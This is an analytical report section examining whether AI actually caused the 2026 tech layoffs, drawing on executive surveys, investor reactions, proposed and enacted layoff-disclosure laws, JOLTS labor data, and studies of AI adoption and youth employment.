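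But the survey provides little evidence about the 78,557 tech layoffs. Yotzov and colleagues sampled firms across the whole economy, while ten companies made 74% of the layoffs in RationalFX's count. Even if Oracle, Amazon and Block had all reported large cuts because of AI, they would have been three answers out of nearly 6,000. The last interviews were in January, about a month after the new models that impressed Dorsey and other Block executives over the holidays. Respondents used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% didn't use it at all, so some may have underestimated what their programmers were doing with it.

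The survey is more useful for checking whether companies in general were exaggerating. The United States has roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, so 0.09% is about 120,000 jobs over three years. Challenger counted about 72,000 cuts that employers attributed to AI from 2023 through 2025. So employers as a whole did not publicly blame AI for far more job losses than executives reported in confidence. The comparison is crude, because the survey measures a net change and depends on the values that Yotzov and colleagues assigned to broad categories. The comparison also stops before 2026, when cuts attributed to AI rose sharply.

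Executives expected AI to affect employment more over the next three years than it had so far. Only 63% thought it would have no effect on employment at their firm, and 26% expected it to reduce employment. The average expected reduction, 0.7%, would be about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. Some British firms' answers to a follow-up question suggested that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. American employees, surveyed separately, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

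This pattern suggests that many executives who blamed AI for layoffs in early 2026 were cutting jobs because of what they expected AI to do. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which reports another survey of executives, found that larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces while smaller ones expected modest gains. That fits the quarter's layoffs, because a few very big employers made most of them.

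### Israeli tech companies

The Israel Innovation Authority surveyed an industry much closer to the one RationalFX counted. Its June 2026 survey covered 289 high-tech companies and followed a December 2025 survey that asked similar questions.

Interviewers also tried not to lead managers toward AI as an answer. They first asked about hiring and layoffs, then about the reasons for layoffs, with AI as one of several options, and only then asked directly about AI.

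| Answer | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributed to layoffs or to closing teams (all companies) | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| Efficiency measures contributed (all companies) | 26% | 28% |
| Reduced hiring because of AI (all companies) | 3% | 9.8% |
| AI had some effect on planned layoffs (companies planning them) | 29% | 33% |
| AI had a significant effect on planned layoffs (companies planning them) | 0% | 17% |

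The last two rows explain a figure that is easy to misread. In its summary, the agency says that the share of companies reporting a "substantial" AI effect on planned layoffs rose from 29% to 50%. In the detailed results, 50% is the share reporting *any* effect, and only 17% called it significant. The agency also says in the summary that some companies recruited new employees because of AI, when those companies had reported reducing hiring because of it.

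Even the corrected figures show a clear change in half a year. They call for some caution, though, because the agency doesn't say how many companies were planning layoffs. If there were 60, for example, the 17% would be about ten companies.

Managers also named AI far more often when asked about it directly. About 7% of all companies picked AI from a list of reasons for past layoffs, while half of the companies planning layoffs said it had affected their plans. The two questions cover different companies and different periods, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But a manager who wouldn't name AI as the reason for a layoff might still agree that it played some part. Companies will probably cite AI more often when journalists ask whether it was a factor than when they ask why jobs were cut.

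Both surveys make deliberate deception look less likely as a general explanation, since companies gain little by misleading a researcher, but the surveys can't rule out sincere mistakes. A manager who has spent a year reading about AI layoffs may believe that AI made a team unnecessary when the company had hired too many people. Asking managers whether they exaggerate AI's role wouldn't reveal this, because mistaken managers would say no.

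### Whether investors reward companies for blaming AI

The usual explanation for AI washing is that investors like it. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, and several colleagues examined hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over the past five years, along with thousands of financial reports and millions of Glassdoor employee reviews. Ma summarized the results in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026).

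On average, share prices hardly moved when companies announced AI-related layoffs. The reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases, though Block's shares jumped when it announced its cuts. Ma adds that in the group's earlier research, announcing AI investments didn't consistently raise share prices either.

This is good evidence against companies being able to reliably lift their share price by saying that AI replaced their workers. It's weaker evidence against AI washing, because a company choosing what to say compares blaming AI with giving another reason for the same cuts, not with making no cuts. Suppose companies' shares would fall 3% if they admitted that sales were weak, but wouldn't move if they blamed AI. The average reaction to AI layoffs would then be zero, but blaming AI would still spare each company a 3% fall. To test this, researchers would have to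 compare similar layoffs that employers explained in different ways.

Investors may also have expected some of the cuts. TD Cowen discussed large layoffs at Oracle two months before they happened, so Oracle's share price could have reflected them well before March 31. A small price change on the day of an announcement therefore doesn't show that investors were indifferent to the layoffs.

Finally, executives act on how they expect the market to react. Ma writes that managers expect both AI investment and job cuts to increase their company's value. Even if they are wrong on average, that expectation could lead them to attribute layoffs to AI, especially after seeing what happened to Block's shares. The study therefore doesn't rule out AI washing, though it suggests the financial reward is small and unreliable.

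Ma and colleagues also provide the cross-company test that the reallocation view needs. They found that announcements of AI-related job cuts became more frequent as companies announced AI investments more often. Ma thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence. But both kinds of announcement have become much more common since 2022, so they could rise together even if neither caused the other. The more direct evidence is that some companies laid people off before investing heavily in AI, to free up money for it, though Ma doesn't say how many.

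Ma argues more broadly that these layoffs defeat their own purpose. Reviews that mentioned AI were much more negative than reviews in general, and companies whose employees felt worse about AI were less productive. Ma concludes that fear of losing their jobs makes employees less productive with AI. Low productivity could also cause the negative feelings about AI, since employees at a struggling company may dislike whatever its managers introduce.

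### Laws that would require employers to say more

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to get better information, and two more states passed laws in 2026.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What employers report or would report |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff form | In use since March 2025 | Whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Layoff rule in force since October 1 | Whether the layoffs are related to the employer's use of AI or another technological change |
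| California SB 951 | Signed September 30, takes effect in July 2027 | Layoffs that AI or automation wholly or substantially caused |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed in June, still unsigned in late August | Yearly numbers of jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI |
| New York automation displacement protection act | Introduced in 2026, not yet law in May | The tasks the employer will automate and who supplies the AI system |
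| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | AI-related layoffs, by companies and federal agencies |

Connecticut's rule should be harder to avoid than New York's checkbox, which an employer can just leave blank. According to National Law Review, every notice of a mass layoff or plant closing in Connecticut has to disclose whether AI or other technology was a contributing factor. The act's phrase "related to", which the law firm Paul Hastings quotes, is also broad enough to include some cuts that AI only partly caused. However, an employer can answer yes because of any technological change, so the answers won't separate AI from other technology.

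California's test is stricter. SB 951 applies when AI or automation displaces workers by replacing or automating their jobs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The bill's test was stricter still before a committee of the California State Assembly proposed adding cuts that AI caused only "in substantial part". A state agency will publish quarterly summaries of the notices. The law doesn't change the penalties or which employers have to give notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

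California's notices should eventually be the most informative of the three states', because many of the companies in RationalFX's count have offices there. But the wording leaves out reallocation, so a company in Oracle's position could truthfully report that AI had replaced nobody.

The AI Labor Information Act would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many positions they had left unfilled because of it, and how many jobs it had created, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The count of unfilled positions would be particularly useful because layoff trackers miss them. Both houses approved the bill in an end-of-session rush, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026).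 At the end of August its sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it, and Giella doesn't include it among the state laws in force in December.

U.S. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Labor would collect the reports and publish a single set of national figures. Representatives from both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

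All of these measures still depend on the employer's account of why it cut jobs, and a law can make it expensive to answer honestly. New York's automation displacement protection act would require employers to describe the tasks they are automating, which would give outsiders something specific to check. But it would also entitle the affected workers to retraining or to a 90-day transition with continued employment or equivalent wages. For a company dismissing 100 programmers who cost $20 million a year, 90 days of pay comes to about $4.9 million. The company could avoid paying this by calling the layoffs a reorganization. Fines of up to $10,000 a day for willful violations would deter it only if the state could prove the real cause of the layoffs.

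## Whether employment and productivity data show displacement

In government payroll surveys, employers report how many people they hired and lost but not whether AI was the reason, so they have little to gain from distorting their answers. The three views of the early 2026 layoffs lead to different predictions about these data.

| | AI is replacing workers | AI is a scapegoat | AI spending costs the jobs |
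|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Rise in work that AI does well | Follow earlier overhiring, weak sales and reorganizations | Rise at companies with large AI budgets |
| Hiring | Falls in the same jobs and stays low | Recovers once companies have shed surplus staff | Falls in most departments but rises for AI and data centers |
| Output per worker | Rises | Rises only if the dismissed staff had little to do | Changes little, because some work stops |
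| Jobs lost | Programming, customer support, junior office work | Managers, duplicated teams, failing products | Whatever saves the most money |

Higher output per worker is weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because it rises whether a company dismisses people whose work AI has taken over or people who had little to do. Hiring and the kinds of jobs lost are better for distinguishing between these explanations.

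### Layoffs in the official data

The main official source on US layoffs is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which samples about 21,000 workplaces. It counts people who left an American payroll during the month, so it leaves out jobs abroad and cuts that employers have announced but not yet made. Its "layoffs and discharges" category is broader than a layoff tracker's because it includes people fired for misconduct and people whose short-term jobs ended.

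JOLTS has no tech sector. The closest sector is "information", which has about 2.8 million employees and includes film studios, broadcasters and newspapers as well as software publishers, telecommunications and web companies. Many IT services firms fall under professional and business services, and most of Amazon's staff probably fall under other sectors.

| Period | Information layoffs per month | Share of the sector's employees |
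|---|---|---|
| 2019 average | 38,800 | 1.4% |
| 2020 average | 55,000 | 2.0% |
| 2021 average | 30,000 | 1.0% |
| 2022 average | 37,600 | 1.2% |
| 2023 average | 33,300 | 1.1% |
| 2024 average | 32,900 | 1.1% |
| 2025 average | 37,300 | 1.3% |
| **January 2026** | **50,000** | **1.8%** |
| **February 2026** | **53,000** | **1.9%** |
| **March 2026** | **66,000** | **2.4%** |
| June to September 2026 average | 45,000 | 1.4% to 2.0% |
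| October 2026 | about 71,000 | – |

The yearly averages come from annual totals in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) and, for 2019 and 2020, from the bureau's older tables. The October figure is the preliminary September number plus the increase of 25,000 in the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026), so it will change if the bureau revises that number for September.

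Layoffs in the sector were higher in 2026 than in the years before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' JOLTS survey counted 169,000 in the first quarter, about 57,000 more than in an average quarter of 2025. That increase is close to the 59,510 layoffs RationalFX counted at American tech companies, but the two figures mostly cover different people. Oracle and Amazon account for 69% of RationalFX's American total. Oracle sent its layoff emails on March 31, and Amazon gave its US staff 90 days from late January to find another job inside the company, so most of those employees would still have been on a payroll when the quarter ended. The increase in JOLTS must come largely from other employers, or from chance.

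Sampling error could explain some of the increase, because the sample for a single sector is small. The information layoff rate rose by 0.5 percentage points between February and March, less than the 0.7 points needed for statistical significance under the test in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes*. Sampling error is a less convincing explanation for the year as a whole. Layoffs were well above the 2025 average in all three months of the first quarter. Their average for June to September was also well above it, though July, at 38,000, was close to normal.

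Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the sector's layoff rate rose from 1.3% in March 2025 to 2.4% in March 2026, the largest increase of any sector. It described this as nearly five times the US average. That is about right for the increase, since the national rate rose by 0.2 points, but the sector's layoff rate was twice the national rate of 1.2%.

The layoffs that make headlines also show up poorly in the survey. RationalFX's series peaked in 2023, at about 430,000 tech layoffs worldwide, yet information-sector layoffs in JOLTS fell that year and were lower than in 2019. Trackers count layoffs at large, well-known companies wherever their staff work, while JOLTS covers all American employers, so cuts at a few famous companies can have little effect on its totals.

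The October figures cast doubt on employers' mentions of AI as a measure of its effects. Information layoffs were higher that month than in any other month in the table, but Challenger counted only 1,265 cuts across the whole economy that employers blamed on AI. People who left in October may have received notice in August or September, but employers seldom cited AI in those months either.

JOLTS doesn't record occupations, so it can't show whether the people leaving were programmers, managers or film crews. Other sectors give a rough check. Layoffs in finance and insurance fell from 37,000 in March 2025 to 27,000 in March 2026. If AI were replacing office workers generally, they should have risen too, because much of the work in that sector involves documents and calculations. Layoffs in professional and business services rose from 377,000 to 527,000 over the same year, but that sector includes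 temporary staffing agencies and cleaners as well as IT consultants, so the rise is hard to interpret.

Across all industries, layoffs at workplaces with at least 5,000 employees rose from 18,000 in February to 42,000 in March, while layoffs at the smallest workplaces fell slightly. This is consistent with the trackers' data, which show layoffs concentrated at a few very large employers.

### Sixty thousand cuts beside normal turnover

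American employers laid off or discharged 5.24 million people in the first quarter of 2026, or about 58,000 a day. RationalFX's count of American tech layoffs for the quarter, 59,510, is about one day's worth, or 1.1% of the total. That share is too high because the count includes people who worked abroad.

The cuts were larger relative to the tech industry. *Tech sector continues downward slide amid modest US job growth in November*, published in December 2025, reports an estimate by the trade association CompTIA that US technology companies employ 5.3 million people. The 59,510 US layoffs would be 1.1% of those jobs. If 55% to 63% of RationalFX's worldwide total was in the United States, which seems more realistic, the share would be between 0.8% and 0.9%.

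A loss of about 1% in a quarter is small compared with the number of people who change jobs. In the information sector alone, employers hired 257,000 people in the first quarter, while 114,000 quit and 169,000 were laid off or discharged. With retirements and transfers included, employers in the sector lost about 35,000 more people than they hired. Tech employment was already falling before 2026. Companies that design computer systems employed about 2.4 million people in November 2025, roughly 41,000 fewer than a year earlier, and telecommunications companies had lost another 15,700.

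These comparisons show that the national layoff rate would have looked almost the same even if AI had replaced every dismissed worker, but they don't show whether AI caused the layoffs. A normal national rate is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI was already causing mass office layoffs across the economy, but not against the claim that it was replacing workers in tech.

### Jobs that employers never fill

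Employers can reduce staff most cheaply by not replacing people who leave. They pay no severance and file no layoff notice, and there is no layoff for journalists to report. If employers in the information sector had decided, because of AI, not to replace one in ten of the 114,000 people who quit in the first quarter, they would have eliminated about 11,000 jobs that no layoff tracker would show. At the same rate, they would eliminate about 46,000 over a year. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce employment mainly in this way.

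Any displacement by AI should affect young workers first, since they are the ones looking for a first job. They also tend to do the simpler programming and support work, which AI handles best.

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could perform. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A November 2025 revision raised the figure to 16%. Older workers in the same occupations saw no comparable decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to carry out tasks, and were much smaller where they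 mostly use it to learn or to check their own work.

The 16% relative decline compares young people's employment in the most exposed occupations with their employment in the least exposed, so it doesn't mean that 16% of the jobs disappeared. If employment grew by 10% in the least exposed occupations and fell by 7.6% in the most exposed, the relative decline would be 16% (0.924 ÷ 1.10 = 0.84). The decline could also happen without layoffs. Everybody aged 22 to 25 turns 26 within four years, so a company that stopped hiring graduates would then have no employees in that age group, even if it never dismissed anyone.

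Critics mostly object to the timing. Demand for programmers was already falling in 2022, when interest rates were rising and tech companies had just finished a hiring spree. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, and few companies could have reorganized around it within months. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of occupations in the American workforce was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived.

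The Stanford study addresses the objection about interest rates in two ways. It compares young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same company and month, which removes the effect of any shock that makes a company cut all its junior staff equally. This is only partly convincing, because a company short of money might cut junior programmers sooner than junior warehouse staff for reasons unrelated to AI. The stronger evidence is that the pattern remains when the researchers exclude tech companies and computer occupations, where overhiring was worst. Interest rates could still explain part of the decline, especially in its first year, but they don't easily explain why it affected young customer service workers outside tech and not their older colleagues.

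People aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so their share could fall a good deal without much change in the national mix of occupations. The Yale and Brookings result could therefore be compatible with such a fall.

The advocacy group TechEquity objects more generally to scoring jobs by their exposure to AI. Its review, *AI & Jobs*, covers 28 of the publications that news articles and opinion pieces cite most often. Thirteen concluded that AI is causing or will cause significant job losses, 13 found the effect unclear, and two expected new jobs to make up for the losses. More than half of the first group used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do. TechEquity argues that neither an AI model nor a non-expert can judge this reliably, that the tasks in a job depend on one another, and that an employer may keep a worker even when AI could do some of the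 work.

Those are serious problems for a forecast that counts every exposed worker as at risk. They matter less for the Stanford study, which uses the scores only to sort occupations and then measures how many people employers had on their payrolls. Random sorting mistakes would usually shrink the measured difference between the groups rather than create one. TechEquity's tally also mixes forecasts with measurements of what has already happened, so its even split doesn't mean the evidence on recent employment is evenly split.

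Sector data from early 2026 give the hiring argument little support. Employers in the information sector hired 95,000 people in March 2026, up from 77,000 a year earlier, and January hiring was also higher than in January 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab instead emphasized job openings, which were 33% lower in March than a year earlier, the steepest fall of any private sector. But in January, according to the first estimates, openings in the sector had been 12% higher than a year earlier. The openings data change direction too quickly to settle the question, and neither series separates graduates from experienced staff, so employers could be hiring more people in total but fewer beginners.

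The Stanford data end in 2025, so they can't show what happened to the people in RationalFX's count. But they suggest that AI was already affecting tech jobs before the large layoffs of 2026, in a way that layoff trackers miss.

### Companies that use AI heavily

If AI replaces workers, companies that use it heavily should employ fewer people than similar companies that don't, or at least produce more with the same number. Two studies from 2026 make this comparison.

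The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* reported in July on a study by Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens of Ramp, which handles company cards and bill payments, and Lisa Simon of the workforce data company Revelio Labs. They matched AI spending at about 22,000 American businesses with monthly records of their employees. Businesses that spent heavily on AI had about 10% more employees two years after adopting it, while those that spent little or nothing had 0.6% fewer.

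Employment also grew in the jobs that should have been most at risk. Entry-level employment at the heavy adopters rose by about 12%. Their engineering staff grew by 7.3%, entry-level engineering staff by 6.3% and customer service staff by 6.3%. Operations was the only department without significant growth.

This finding is better evidence against a simple rule that buying AI leads to job losses than for The Jerusalem Post's conclusion that executives were wrong to blame AI for layoffs. Growing businesses have more money to try new tools, and many AI products charge for each user, so a business that plans to hire more people will also spend more on AI. The growth may have caused the spending. To tell which caused which, the researchers would need businesses that adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

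Like the executive survey, the study gives a small business about as much weight as a very large one. AI could increase employment at thousands of young companies while a few large ones cut tens of thousands of jobs.

In the second study, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) followed 510 large companies in the S&P 500 share index from 2016 to 2025. They extracted the paragraphs about AI from each company's annual reports and had an AI model score them from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). They chose annual reports because US law forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements in them.

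By 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which means they were using AI in production and expected financial results from it. In 2022, 5% had scored 4 or 5. Technology companies were far ahead, at 62%.

Yu and colleagues found no significant link between a company's score and its revenue per employee. This is evidence against AI having widely replaced workers at large companies up to 2025, since a company that needed fewer people for the same sales would have higher revenue per employee. Among technology companies, those with more employees had higher scores. Large companies can afford to adopt AI sooner, so this doesn't show that AI led them to hire.

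The study found no significant link with capital expenditure either, and attributed the surge in tech investment to fewer than six companies over two years. The reallocation view may explain the layoffs at Oracle and some of those at Meta, but most companies that use AI aren't building data centers and have no comparable costs.

Yu and colleagues describe their results as associations, not effects. Only about 55 companies scored 5 in 2025, most of them recent adopters, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain in output per worker. The scores also depend on what companies wrote in their annual reports, where false statements are riskier than in press releases but true ones can still be vague. The data end before the better coding tools that impressed Block's executives at the end of 2025 could have had much effect. Although the study is a good guide to how little had changed at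 most large companies by then, it reveals little about what AI did at companies like Block in 2026.

### The national picture in late 2026

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). It had been 4.6% a year earlier. In October there were 569,000 more job openings, 324,000 fewer layoffs and 320,000 more quits than a year before. Workers tend to quit when they expect to find another job. Axios' *Job openings dipped while hiring rose in June* (2026) concluded in August that fears of mass job loss from AI "simply haven't come true". Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data company Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* in October that employment data showed no sign of AI taking over jobs on a mass scale.

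The low unemployment rate can understate job losses because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The labor force shrank by about a million people over the year, to roughly 170 million. Counting another million people as unemployed would bring the rate back to about 4.6%. That figure is an upper limit on the effect of discouraged workers, not an estimate, because retirement and lower immigration can also shrink the labor force.

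Hiring was also weaker by the end of the year. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Leisure and hospitality alone lost 31,000 jobs that month, and AI is unlikely to be the reason for losses in that sector.

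Productivity figures don't show a sudden change either. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was near the bottom of its range over the previous two years, but it should have been rising if AI had begun to do a large share of the country's work.

The layoffs that employers blamed on AI were too few to show up in national productivity data. Challenger counted 142,393 of them from January to November, about 0.1% of private-sector jobs. If AI had taken over all of that work with no loss of output, national output per hour would have risen by about 0.1%, or perhaps 0.3% if those employees produced three times as much as the average worker. Output per hour ordinarily fluctuates by more than that from quarter to quarter.

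The unemployment rate is just as insensitive to one industry. If the information sector lost a tenth of its jobs, about 280,000, and none of those people found other work, the national rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. In September 2026, a smaller increase in the sector's layoffs did not show in the national total. Layoffs nationwide were 175,000 lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted*, while layoffs in the information sector were 8,000 higher.

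New jobs, including those AI creates, can also hide losses in the employment totals. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and saw AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. The difference of 111,000 jobs is not a reliable measure of AI's net effect, because the layoff figure leaves out people whom companies never hired and the construction figure depends on what the trend would have been.

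The construction jobs fit the reallocation view well, since money that a software company saves on payroll may end up paying electricians. But the programmers who lose their jobs are rarely the people hired as electricians, and the two groups often live in different states. Most of the construction work will also end when the buildings are finished.
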